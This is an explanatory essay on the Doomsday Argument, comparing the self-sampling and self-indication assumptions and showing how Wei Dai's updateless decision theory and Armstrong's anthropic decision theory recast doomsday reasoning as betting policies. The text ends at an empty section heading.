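# Updateless Decision Theory and the Doomsday Argument

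## The Doomsday Argument and the two rules for updating on birth rank

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last, based on birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. People alive today would be among the first tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live if humanity survives and spreads, but somewhere near the middle if it dies out within a few centuries. According to the argument, an early end is therefore more probable than we would estimate from ordinary risks (war, disease, asteroid impacts) alone.

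Much of the disagreement over the Doomsday Argument is about how people should update, or revise their probabilities, on the fact of their own birth rank. Updateless decision theory, an approach to rational choice that Wei Dai developed on mailing lists and the forum LessWrong, omits this update and instead addresses how people should act. One would want to omit the update because the two standard rules for it give very different probabilities.

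The astrophysicist Brandon Carter came up with the argument around 1983 and presented it in lectures that remained largely unpublished, according to *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994). The philosopher John Leslie put it into print in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later isolated the assumption it rests on, but he thinks the argument ultimately fails, as he writes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). J. Richard Gott published a separate version in 1993 that predicts how long a thing will last from its age alone, ignoring everything else we know about the risks.

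### The argument in numbers

Suppose only two futures are possible. In one, doom comes soon and 200 billion humans ever live. In the other, humanity survives and 200 trillion humans ever live. After weighing the ordinary evidence, a person thinks there is a 10% chance that doom comes soon and a 90% chance that humanity survives. These probabilities are the prior, which the person holds before counting their own existence or birth rank as evidence.

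The person's birth rank is about 100 billion, in line with the estimate of Kopf and colleagues that we are among the first hundred billion or so humans. "Soon" is a loose word because the hypotheses count births, not years. Doom soon allows another 100 billion births, which would take about 670 years with a steady population of 12 billion and lives of 80 years, the figures Bostrom uses for illustration.

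Leslie held that, without evidence to the contrary, you should regard your position in history as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Bostrom turned this into a rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. For now, let that class be all humans who ever live. SSA only fixes certain conditional probabilities, as Bostrom (2001) explains in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, and does not require that a random draw took place. If N humans ever live, the probability of having any particular birth rank is 1/N for ranks up to N and zero for higher ranks.

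Bayes' rule does the rest. Multiply each prior by the probability of the observed rank under that hypothesis:

- Doom soon: 0.1 × 1/(200 billion) = 5 × 10⁻¹³
- Survival: 0.9 × 1/(200 trillion) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵

The odds of doom soon to survival rise from 1:9 to 1000:9, which raises the probability of doom soon from 10% to about 99.1%.

A birth rank of 100 billion gives the same answer as any other rank up to 200 billion, because only the ratio of the two totals, 1,000, matters. As Leslie stressed, the argument multiplies whatever odds of doom soon a person started with by 1,000, so the final probability depends on the starting one. Someone who started with a one-in-a-million probability of doom soon would end at about 0.1% and could remain fairly relaxed.

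### Is a birth rank like a ball from an urn?

The Doomsday Argument is usually illustrated with urns. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom (1996) imagines two, one with ten numbered balls and the other with a million. You draw a ball from the left urn without knowing which urn it is, and get number 7. If the chances were even before, it is now 99.999% likely that the left urn holds ten balls. Any particular ball is improbable in a large urn, but the draw is still evidence because number 7 is much more probable if the urn holds ten balls than if it holds a million. The same reasoning answers the common objection that a low birth rank proves nothing because every rank is improbable.

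A harder objection is that nobody ever drew their birth rank, because people have always known roughly when they live. Bostrom's early answer used Leslie's thought experiment about a chamber in which you have forgotten your rank. In the running example, SSA gives an 89.9% chance that you will discover a rank above 200 billion, which would refute doom soon, and a 10.1% chance that you will discover a lower rank, which would raise the probability of doom soon to 99.1%. Weighted by their chances, these results average to the original 10%, as they must if your beliefs are coherent. So anyone who agrees that a high rank would have refuted doom soon must accept that a low rank supports it. Bostrom argued that this holds even if you knew your rank all along, provided you had never fully taken it into account.

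Bostrom was more guarded six years later. For the chamber's result to apply to us, there must be a definite situation in which a person has all our evidence about the risks but no information about their birth rank, and in which SSA gives the rational probabilities. Bostrom tried to construct one with alien civilisations, but it failed because the person still knew their place within the human species. He left this as a loose end that sceptics may use against the argument. It seems a real gap, though not a refutation. SSA gives plausible answers in artificial cases where people start out ignorant of their position, and its defenders extend it to our own case, where nobody started out that way.

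### The possible people

The second rule, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), starts with the fact that you exist. Under it, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers. Olum (2000) applies it to the same two totals in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

Under SIA, the person first updates on the fact that they exist. The surviving world contains 1,000 times as many people, so the odds of doom to survival move from 1:9 to 1:9,000. The person then updates on their birth rank. Given that they exist, a rank of 100 billion is 1,000 times more probable if doom comes soon, exactly as under SSA, so the odds return to 1:9. In general, SIA multiplies each world's prior by N and updating on the rank divides it by N, so the prior is unchanged for every world large enough to contain the rank. The table tracks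 the person's credence, or degree of belief, in doom soon.

| Stage | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 10% |
| After counting one's own existence | 10% | about 0.01% |
| After learning the birth rank | 99.1% | 10% |

Olum credits Dennis Dieks with first discussing the idea, in the early 1990s. Kopf and colleagues proved the exact cancellation in 1994. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock also defended the idea in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept that, given that we exist, our existing now favours an earlier doom, but add that our existing at all favours a later one.

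Whether the first step is legitimate depends on how one thinks about people who might have existed but do not. Olum illustrates this with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA you should be 99% sure of heads, and under SIA only 50%. Olum then supposes that an experimenter instead picks the ten or thousand subjects at random from a very large pool, and you are among them. Everyone should agree that being picked is evidence for tails, and that a low room number then brings you back to 50%. But if the experimenter had guaranteed you a place however the coin landed, being picked is not evidence about the coin, and the low room number makes you 99% sure of heads.

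Olum thinks that assuming your existence was guaranteed makes no sense as a model of the real world, because the guarantee cannot hold for everyone. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand people must exist without a guarantee, yet each of them would reason as if they had one. Leslie replies that SIA rests on an absurd picture in which we were once "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with better prospects the more bodies there were. Olum's symmetry argument does not need the souls, but it does need merely possible people to count in the same way as actual ones, which Leslie denies.

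### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA's answer depends on the reference class, which the rule doesn't specify. SIA avoids this difficulty here. The 99.1% figure assumed a class of all humans, but Leslie wondered about "our much-modified descendants, perhaps with three arms or with godlike intelligence". Suppose that in the surviving world everyone after the first 200 billion is a descendant of this kind. If the class includes them, the probability of doom soon is still 99.1%. If it excludes them, the class has 200 billion members in both worlds, so a rank of 100 billion is equally probable in both and the probability of doom soon stays at 10%. Under SIA the probability is 10% either way, because SIA multiplies each world's probability by the size of the class, and the chance of having a particular rank is one divided by that size, so the size cancels.

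Leslie held that you may choose any reference class, because a different class only means a different question, and a suitable prior can offset any class that gives silly results. Bostrom replied with a case where the question stays fixed. Suppose that the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. You belong to both groups and want to know the chance that this happens before 2100. The two classes give different answers from the same prior. Bostrom's argument seems stronger, although his own later view, that the choice of class is partly subjective, does little to help anyone who wants a single probability.

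The dispute over reference classes continues. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) takes up an updating rule that the statistician Radford Neal briefly mentioned in 2006, which has a sampling step like that of SSA. The paper argues that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference so long as the class is large enough, and leaves a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

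### What each rule costs

Even with the reference class settled, SSA has strange consequences. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom takes the class to be all observers and imagines Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. The ordinary chance of pregnancy is about one half. But if Eve conceives, she and Adam will have been the first two of billions, which is extremely improbable under SSA, so she should put the risk below one in a billion. In a second story, Adam firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. The deer ordinarily had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of appearing that morning, but SSA implies that Adam, having made his resolution, should be nearly certain it will.

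Bostrom argues that SSA does not imply that Adam's resolution would cause the deer to appear, any more than a falling barometer causes rain. The resolution would give Adam a reason to expect the deer, but he would almost certainly be wrong. Under SSA, he should still stay in bed and wait for the deer. Bostrom found this conclusion repugnant enough to look for a more general theory in which the reference class can vary.

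Olum also thinks something is wrong with a rule whose probabilities don't match the bets that would win most over endless repetitions. If God tosses the coin many times, there will be many groups of ten and many groups of a thousand, all of them actual, and even Leslie agrees that a person in one of the first ten rooms should then give roughly even odds. The 99% holds only for a single toss. Leslie accepts this and gives up the idea that probabilities should match those bets.

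SIA's drawback appears earlier in the calculation, before the person in the running example knows their birth rank. Their existence alone makes them about 99.99% sure that humanity survives. Learning their birth rank cancels this shift toward populous worlds, but when no birth rank is available, the shift remains. This is the source of the standard objection to SIA, Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher.

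Leslie also objected to SIA with an example from astronomy. The astronomer Marochnik suggested that planets occur only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, where the stars keep pace with the spiral arms. If the Sun's position were measured for the first time and found to be close to that distance, this would seem to strongly support Marochnik's theory over a rival on which planets are everywhere. But suppose the two theories were equally credible before anyone counted observers. SIA would then make the rival far more probable before the measurement, because the rival implies many more observers, and the successful prediction would only make the theories equally probable again. Olum accepts this result and admits that it is quite counterintuitive.

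Neither side can show that the other has made an arithmetic error, and Kopf and colleagues say they have not proved the Doomsday Argument wrong. If the 10% is the probability that a history of 200 billion people occurs, whether or not you are in it, their assumptions leave it at 10% after you learn your rank. If it is the probability that you are in such a history, learning your rank makes doom soon more likely. The person in the example estimated the 10% from the risks of war and asteroids, but those risks do not settle which of the two probabilities it is. With the same prior and the same birth rank, the probability of doom soon is 99.1% under SSA and 10% under SIA.

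## How an updateless agent treats its birth rank

The updateless approach started as a way to avoid relying on a reference class. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message to an internet mailing list, imagined an oracle that answers people's questions so as to maximise some measure of social welfare. The oracle is not conscious, so most proposals for the reference class exclude it, and under those proposals it cannot treat itself as a random draw from the class. It can still choose its answers by simulating all the possible worlds, finding every instance of itself that is considering the same question, and working out what would happen if they all gave the same answer. It then gives the answer with the best results.

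Dai argued that people can follow the same procedure. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. There are worlds where it landed heads and worlds where it landed tails, with indistinguishable instances of you in both. You can compare what happens if all of these instances accept the bet with what happens if they all refuse, without asking how probable heads is.

Puzzles about one's own existence and position first led Dai toward UDT, as Dai recalled in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Dai's 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is, such as not knowing one's birth rank. Dai does not seem to have published a full doomsday calculation, so the one below applies Dai's definitions to the two futures of 200 billion and 200 trillion people.

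### From actions to policies

Dai turned the procedure into a decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The theory treats each possible world as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm at one or more points. Choosing an action fixes what the algorithm returns wherever it runs on the same input, so the agent compares actions by their effects in all those places. The agent never sets a world's probability to zero and rescales the rest. If nothing in a world depends on the choice, that world adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, and the agent can ignore it.

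Some worlds that an observation appears to rule out do depend on the agent's choice. In Counterfactual Mugging, one of Dai's examples, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying seems only to lose you $100. But if you start with $100, a rule of paying leaves you with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 under a rule of refusing.

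The 2009 version, now called UDT1, picks the best action for the input the agent has received. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall strategy (see Dai's comment on *UDT1.01*), but they don't always. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and lets you choose $10 or $20, but will pay only if you would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If you expect that you would choose $10 after tails, your best choice after heads is also $10, and vice versa. You can therefore get stuck on $10, even though you would get more by choosing $20 whichever way the coin lands.

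Dai fixed this in 2010 with UDT1.1, which compares whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation the agent might make. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the choice as a formula:

f* = argmax over f of Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy and E is a complete history of the world. M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the history's value to the agent. For each policy, the agent multiplies the two and adds up the products over all histories. It then picks f*, the policy with the largest total. When it observes X, it does what f* prescribes for X. The probabilities in the formula are not conditional on X, so the agent chooses f* without updating on what it has seen.

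### Betting on survival

Suppose a bookmaker who already knows humanity's fate offers every person one bet. The bet pays $1 if humanity survives and costs $L if doom comes soon, and each person feels the gain or loss at once. The largest L worth accepting gives the fair odds on survival. Assume the agent values the sum of everyone's payoffs, and that everyone who makes the same observation makes the same choice.

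First, let everyone bet before they learn their birth rank.

1. List the worlds and their priors. Doom soon has a 10% prior and 200 billion people, and survival has a 90% prior and 200 trillion.
2. List the observations. There is only one, that you exist and have the offer, so the only policies are to accept or to refuse.
3. Count who acts on it. If the policy is to accept, 200 billion people take the bet in one world and 200 trillion in the other.
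4. Add up the results. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 200 trillion × $1 − 0.1 × 200 billion × $L, or $180 trillion − $20 billion × L. Refusing is worth nothing.
5. Choose the policy. Accepting is better whenever L is below 9,000, so the fair odds on survival are 9,000:1.

Now suppose everyone learns their rank before betting. A policy can give a different answer for each rank, and the agent can choose each answer separately because it adds up the payoffs. Exactly one person has rank 100 billion, whether doom comes soon or humanity survives. Accepting at that rank is therefore worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $L, which is positive whenever L is below 9. The fair odds are 9:1 at this and every other rank up to 200 billion, the same as the prior odds. Anyone with a higher rank should accept whatever L is, because such ranks exist only if humanity survives.

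Knowing its birth rank helps an updateless agent even though its prior stays fixed. If L is 100, people who don't know their ranks should all accept the bet, for an expected total of $178 trillion. If they know their ranks, the first 200 billion should refuse and everyone after them should accept, which raises the expected total to $179.82 trillion.

These odds match the SIA column of the earlier table, where the odds on survival were 9,000:1 before the rank was known and 9:1 afterwards. Under SIA the person's credence changes, whereas the updateless agent keeps its 10% and 90% throughout and only the number of people who act on the policy changes. Dai has described such a bet as a transfer of wealth between possible worlds. Before people know their ranks, accepting the bet sends money to a world with 1,000 times as many recipients as there are payers in the other world. An agent who cares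 about average payoffs, or only about their own, would value this transfer differently.

The 9,000:1 figure also assumes that the bettors' decisions are linked, meaning that they cannot vary independently, for example because the bettors reason identically. But people don't all reason alike, and most of those who have already lived never considered a bet on human survival. In general, the fair odds are the prior odds of 9:1 multiplied by the ratio of linked bettors in the surviving world to those in the doomed one. If only people who have heard of the Doomsday Argument are linked, and both worlds contain equally many of them, the fair odds are 9:1 even before anyone learns their rank. So Dai's procedure still needs something like a reference class, but who belongs to it depends on how people actually make decisions. The result for rank 100 billion is less sensitive to this assumption because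 each world has only one person at that rank.

### Why an asteroid warning still matters

It might seem that an agent who never updates would have to ignore an approaching asteroid. It doesn't, because its policy can prescribe one action if there is a warning and another if there isn't. Suppose astronomers will raise an alarm with 80% probability if doom comes soon and with 10% probability if humanity survives. There are now four possible histories:

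| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Doom soon | 8% | 2% |
| Survival | 9% | 81% |

A person at rank 100 billion who hears the alarm exists in only two of these histories, with priors of 8% and 9%. That person's best policy is to accept the bet only if L is below 9/8, so the fair odds on survival fall from 9:1 to 9:8. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The alarm changes the odds because it is more probable in one world than in the other. Knowing the rank does not change them, since exactly one person has rank 100 billion in each world.

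In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the LessWrong user cousin_it writes that "you're all your copies at once" until you learn which copy you are. You choose for every copy that has the same information as you, and evidence narrows down which copies these are. Copies with different information make a separate decision, so worlds that contain only those copies usually add the same amount to the total whichever option you choose, and don't affect which option is best.

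Dai's own example is an urn with five red and five white balls. An agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and wants the best average score. It compares rules for predicting each colour from past draws, averaging each rule's score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. The best rule gives red a probability equal to the proportion of the remaining balls that are red: 1/2 for the first draw, 4/9 for the second if the first ball was red, and 3/8 for the third if the first two were red. These are the ordinary Bayesian predictions.

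### Counting the same people twice

The easiest mistake in these calculations is to count the extra people in the surviving world twice. Suppose a person who does not know their rank updates by SIA and reaches odds of 9,000:1 on survival. They then reason that their decision is linked to everyone else's, so survival means 1,000 times as many winning bets, and they multiply by 1,000 again to get 9,000,000:1.

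At those odds they would accept a bet with L at $1 million. If everyone accepts, the expected gain under the prior is $180 trillion and the expected loss is $20,000 trillion, so anyone choosing a policy in advance would reject the bet.

The number of people should be counted once, either in the probabilities or in the payoffs. Causal decision theory counts only what your own act causes, here the payoff of your own bet. Evidential decision theory counts everything your act is evidence for, including the bets of people who reason as you do. The table shows the odds each combination gives before anyone knows their rank.

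| Probabilities | Payoffs counted | Odds on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, with no update | All linked bets | 9,000:1 |
| SSA | All linked bets | 9,000:1 |
| SIA | Own bet only | 9,000:1 |
| SIA | All linked bets | 9,000,000:1 |

Jessica Taylor generalised the third row in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Taylor proved that when an agent acts only on its current observation, the best policy is always consistent with causal decision theory and SIA. Some worse policies are also consistent with them, such as choosing $10 in the coin example. A comment on Taylor's post credits Briggs with showing that evidential decision theory with SSA also matches the best advance plan in some cases. Once people know their ranks, however, this approach gives 9:1 only if the reference class includes only people who have made the same observation. With all humans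 in the class, SSA would still make the probability of doom soon 99.1%.

Double counting also arises in problems that don't involve extinction. *EDT with updating double counts* considers a calculator that is right 99% of the time and reports that a mathematical statement is true. The sensible odds are 99:1. If many people whose decisions are linked ask their own calculators the same question, 99 of them see the correct answer for every one who sees the wrong answer. An evidential reasoner who updates on the report and then also counts the linked bettors gets 99 × 99, or 9,801:1, a probability of 99.99%.

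### When the choice affects who exists

Accepting or refusing the doomsday bet does not change how many people live. Updating is harder to defend when the agent's choice does change that number, because the agent can then seem to improve its prospects by changing how many observers see a good outcome.

A comment on *EDT with updating double counts* describes a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100. You plan to buy it and make 1,000 copies of yourself if it wins. Under SIA, there are 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 expected winners and 0.99 expected losers, so you have a 91% chance of being a winner. Combining SIA with evidential decision theory therefore values the plan at $91, compared with the $10 you would have by not buying, even though the ticket still wins only 1% of the time. The comment calls this "a pretty decisive argument" against the versions of the combination it considers, but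 says some change might rescue them.

In a thought experiment from LessWrong, a predictor wakes you from suspended animation in 2100 and may give you a button that does nothing except hurt you. You get the button only if humanity has survived and the predictor expected you to press it, or if humanity has died out and the predictor expected you not to. Suppose the prior probability of survival was 90% and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

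If you intend to press, you will receive the button with probability 0.891 in worlds where humanity survived and 0.001 in worlds where it did not. Given that you hold the button, survival is then about 99.9% probable. If you intend not to press, those probabilities are 0.009 and 0.099, and survival is about 8.3% probable given that you hold the button. Someone who updates separately for each choice will conclude that pressing is strong evidence that humanity survived, and is therefore worth the pain.

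But humanity's fate was settled before you woke up, and its prior probability of survival is 90% under either policy. Your choice affects only whether you get the button and whether it hurts you, so an updateless agent doesn't press it. A defender of updating could reply that the mistake is using a different posterior for each choice, and that causal decision theory also refuses to press. That seems right in this case, but the updateless agent gets the answer without a special rule for observations that its own choice helps cause.

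### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical evidence favours neither, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger world a trillion times more probable.

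Dai turned this story into a decision problem in 2009. The experiment costs one dollar. If people skip it and wrongly assume that the larger world is real, they will build a power plant based on the wrong theory, and it will explode and kill someone. An updateless agent leaves both theories at 50%, but a trillion times as many people face this decision in the larger world. So for each person that a policy of skipping the experiment kills in the smaller world, it saves a trillion people a dollar each in the larger one.

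So the agent never becomes confident that the larger world is the real one, but it may still act as the philosopher recommends. That choice depends on whether a trillion savings of one dollar outweigh a death. Dai compared this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Dai concluded that UDT turns problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical ones.

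One LessWrong reader objected that they cared only about whichever world was real and would pay for the experiment. Dai answered with Counterfactual Mugging, arguing that if you expect to face the predictor's coin, you want your future self to care about both outcomes, because you are better off now if it does. This is a good reason to adopt such a policy beforehand, but it has less force for someone who never had the chance to commit and doesn't care at all about other possible worlds.

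Dai saw three ways to respond to the link between anthropics and ethics. People with firm views about probability could adjust their morality to fit, and people with firm moral views could adjust their probabilities. Or they could deny that the two belong together and reject the approach. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two, arguing at one time that individuals should be weighted by a measure of complexity, and at another that the choice of prior might be more or less arbitrary. The doomsday bet rests on a similar moral assumption, since the odds of 9,000:1 are fair only if giving a dollar to each of 200 trillion people is 1,000 times as good as giving a dollar to each of 200 billion.

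## How Armstrong's theory ties doomsday bets to the agent's values

The fair odds of 9,000:1 on survival hold only for an agent who adds up everyone's payoffs. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011, revised 2017) builds a theory around this dependence on values. Anthropic decision theory (ADT) assigns no probability to being one observer rather than another. Instead, it determines which bets an agent should accept based on what the agent cares about.

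In the discussion of a 2017 post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong called ADT "nothing but a fragment of UDT applied to anthropic problems". He presented it separately because he could derive it from assumptions that people who study anthropics would find natural, and he hoped it would lead them to UDT. One commenter thought ADT was equivalent to UDT1, Dai's first version of UDT. The difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 does not matter for the doomsday bet.

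### A coupon for Sleeping Beauty

Armstrong develops the theory on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without being told what day it is. If a fair coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, she takes a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wakes on Tuesday, again without being told the day. SSA, with her awakenings as the reference class, gives tails a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. SIA gives 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

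Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £x for it, its expected value depends on how she combines the results of her awakenings:

- If she adds them up, the coupon is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should pay up to £2/3.
- If she averages them, it is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, so she should pay up to £1/2.

These prices equal the SIA and SSA probabilities of tails, but both calculations use a 50% chance of tails. They differ only in whether two equal gains count as two or as one. A Beauty who doesn't care about herself at all and wants money only for some cause (Armstrong's examples are hugging sick orphans and drowning kittens) also pays up to £2/3, because two winning coupons bring the cause twice as much as one.

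Armstrong used three principles in 2011 to get from these sums to what Beauty should do when she wakes:

- **Consistency:** if two copies of an agent have the same knowledge and preferences, neither would give up anything of value to change what the other would do. Beauty therefore carries out the plan she would have chosen on Sunday.
- **Total agent:** identical agents with the same preferences decide as if a single agent controlled all their linked decisions. This covers a variant in which a machine creates one or two people and there is no Sunday self to make a plan.
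- **Isomorphic decisions:** if two problems have the same worlds, probabilities, agents, linked choices and payoffs, agents should decide them alike.

The 2017 revision states its principles differently, as anthropic diachronic consistency and the irrelevance of outside and inside details. Armstrong conceded in 2011 that some people would find one version of the second principle too strong, because it assumes that creating or destroying extra copies makes no difference. Someone who rejects it can still accept the £2/3 for the ordinary Beauty, who has a Sunday self, but not for the people the machine creates. Human beings are more like the people the machine creates, since nobody makes a plan before being born.

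### Which decisions are linked

An agent following ADT finds all the decisions linked with its own, then maximises expected utility as if it controlled all of them. It uses the probabilities that ordinary evidence supports, without adjusting them for its own existence or position. Armstrong counts two decisions as linked if both agents can prove that they will choose alike, even after taking the link itself into account. The decisions of two strangers who would each pick up a £20 note are not linked, because if one left it on the ground, the other would still take it.

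Agents can be linked without being identical. Suppose that after tails there are two agents devoted to the same cause, one of whom dislikes trading and suffers a penalty worth 5p if she buys. At a price of 60p, each expects buying to bring the cause 10p if they are linked. The reluctant trader still expects to gain 5p after the penalty, so both buy, and their assumption that they were linked is correct. At 66p the expected gain is only 1p, which is less than the penalty. Only the other agent would buy at that price, so the two cannot be linked.

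As in Dai's procedure, the linked decisions replace a reference class. Human beings would find it hard to prove that two decisions are linked, though, and Armstrong thought that working with the probability of a link would be more useful in practice. He left that for later work.

### Two utilitarians and one bet

If everyone accepts the earlier doomsday bet before knowing their rank, the average payoff is a gain of $1 in the surviving world and a loss of $L in the doomed one, however many people each world contains. An average utilitarian therefore values accepting at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $L, so the fair odds on survival are 9:1.

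Once people know their ranks, an average utilitarian divides the payoff of the one person with rank 100 billion by everyone who ever lives, so accepting at that rank is worth:

0.9 × $1/(200 trillion) − 0.1 × $L/(200 billion)

This is positive only if L is below 0.009, so the fair odds are now 9:1,000. The table compares these odds with those of a total utilitarian and with the odds at which someone who updates by SIA or SSA would bet on their own behalf.

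| | Before learning the rank | After learning the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian using ADT | 9,000:1 | 9:1 |
| SIA | 9,000:1 | 9:1 |
| Average utilitarian using ADT | 9:1 | 9:1,000 |
| SSA | 9:1 | 9:1,000 |

In both pairs, learning the rank divides the odds by 1,000, though neither utilitarian has revised the 10% prior for doom soon.

The 2017 revision of Armstrong's paper gets the same effect from a choice between two coupons. Coupon X pays £1 if humanity survives, which has probability p. Coupon Y pays £1 if some unrelated event happens, which also has probability p. If humanity survives, Ω people will ever live, and otherwise ω people will. For an average utilitarian, the coupons are worth:

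- X: p/Ω
- Y: p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

With p at 90% and the usual populations, coupon X is worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to an average utilitarian and coupon Y about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 101 times as much. Y is worth more because it can pay out in the doomed world, where £1 raises the average 1,000 times as much as in the surviving one. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the coupons, since each is worth £0.90.

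### The revealed probability of survival

An observer who didn't know this agent's values might conclude that it expects doom. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* formalizes this inference with a revealed probability, the probability an observer would infer from an agent's bets after assuming what the agent values.

Let the average utilitarian choose between a certain £1 and a larger prize that it receives only if humanity survives. The certain £1 is worth p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω, and each pound of the prize is worth p/Ω. With the running numbers, the agent prefers the prize only if it is more than about £112. An observer who takes it for a total utilitarian will infer that it gives survival a probability of 1/112, or about 0.9%. In general, the revealed probability is:

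p′ = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]

This is also the probability of survival under SSA, which multiplies each world's prior by 1/Ω or 1/ω. The average utilitarian multiplies the priors by the same fractions, because each person's payoff makes up that share of the average. So the two match exactly for any prior and any two populations, provided that the person exists in both worlds. The agent's bets on events unrelated to survival reflect the ordinary probabilities of those events, which the Doomsday Argument also leaves unchanged.

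*Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Armstrong, turns the bet into a choice about when to consume resources. An agent can consume some now or a larger amount in 20 years, but a disaster may end humanity in the meantime. If the chance of disaster is 10%, a total utilitarian waits if the later amount is more than 1.11 times the amount available now. An average utilitarian waits only if it is more than 112 times as large, the same factor as before.

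### Selfish agents

Selfish copies do not share a goal, so the first two principles do not apply to them, and in 2011 Armstrong used the third instead. A selfish Beauty who buys the coupon loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails, and doesn't care what the other copy wins. An average utilitarian faces the same payoffs, so both should pay up to £1/2. The 2017 revision distinguishes "psychologically selfish" agents, who still bet as SSA recommends, from other selfish agents, who bet as SIA recommends.

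These two results come from two ways of imagining your own stake in the doomsday bet. If you are sure to be somebody, whichever world is real, your chance of having rank 100 billion is one in 200 billion if doom comes soon and one in 200 trillion if humanity survives. The best rule for that rank is then to accept odds of 9:1,000. If you are instead one particular possible person, who might never have been born, you are more likely to exist if humanity survives, because more people are born. But your chance of being born with rank 100 billion is the same in both worlds, so the fair odds are 9:1. The disagreement over guaranteed existence in Olum's coin-toss experiment reappears here as a question about self-interest.

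Both calculations assume that you keep to a rule you chose before you knew your rank. Armstrong examined that assumption using a story in which Adam and Eve have a 50% chance of having a trillion trillion descendants. One coupon pays them £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 if they have all trillion trillion. If Adam and Eve decide as themselves, the two coupons are worth the same.

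Armstrong then imagined that every human begins life as a rational baby who doesn't yet know who it is. The baby must be Adam or Eve if the couple has no descendants, and is almost certainly someone else if they do. A selfish baby therefore values the first coupon about 500 billion trillion times as highly as the second. If babies can commit their later selves to this rate, Adam and Eve will keep trading at it, as if they were nearly certain to remain childless. Otherwise, Adam and Eve will value the coupons equally once they learn who they are.

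Nobody was ever a baby like that, so a selfish person who has always known roughly when they live would bet on survival at the prior odds of 9:1, unless they feel bound by commitments they never had the chance to make.

### From 2011 to 2017

Armstrong took several years to find a doomsday bet that he thought was natural. After the 2011 paper he said, admitting that he was oversimplifying, that selfish agents may have a doomsday problem but won't care about it, while selfless agents would care but don't have one. By 2015 he had concluded that ADT contains no real Doomsday argument. An agent's choice in the obvious test, a decision that changes humanity's chance of survival, depends mostly on whether it wants future generations to exist, so he looked instead at how agents discount the future.

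In Armstrong's model, each generation can consume a resource or leave it for the next, which will get r times as much out of it. Humanity survives to the next generation with probability p, and each further generation multiplies the total number of people who have ever lived by q. (Armstrong introduced p as the chance of extinction, but the calculation works only if it is the chance of survival.)

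A total utilitarian waits if pr is greater than 1. An average utilitarian also divides the later benefit by a population q times as large, so it waits only if pr/q is greater than 1. If p is 0.8 and q is 1.2, the total utilitarian waits when r exceeds 1.25 and the average utilitarian when r exceeds 1.5. An observer who mistook the average utilitarian for a total utilitarian would infer that it estimates the chance of survival at 67% per generation, when its estimate is 80%.

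This difference appears without any linked decisions. An average utilitarian who uses ADT must choose one policy for all generations, which can make the agent more or less patient. Suppose one distant generation will triple the total population. If its decision is considered alone, its members should wait only if r exceeds 3.75, but a single policy for every generation would keep the threshold close to 1.5. If the total hardly grew in that generation, the single policy would raise the threshold instead. Armstrong inferred that the apparent fear of doom comes from average utilitarianism and that anthropic reasoning does not reliably strengthen it.

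The 2017 post supplied the missing doomsday-like bet but kept this diagnosis. According to Armstrong, the average utilitarian merely behaves in a way that would mislead someone who mistook it for a total utilitarian.

### A doomsday argument from SIA

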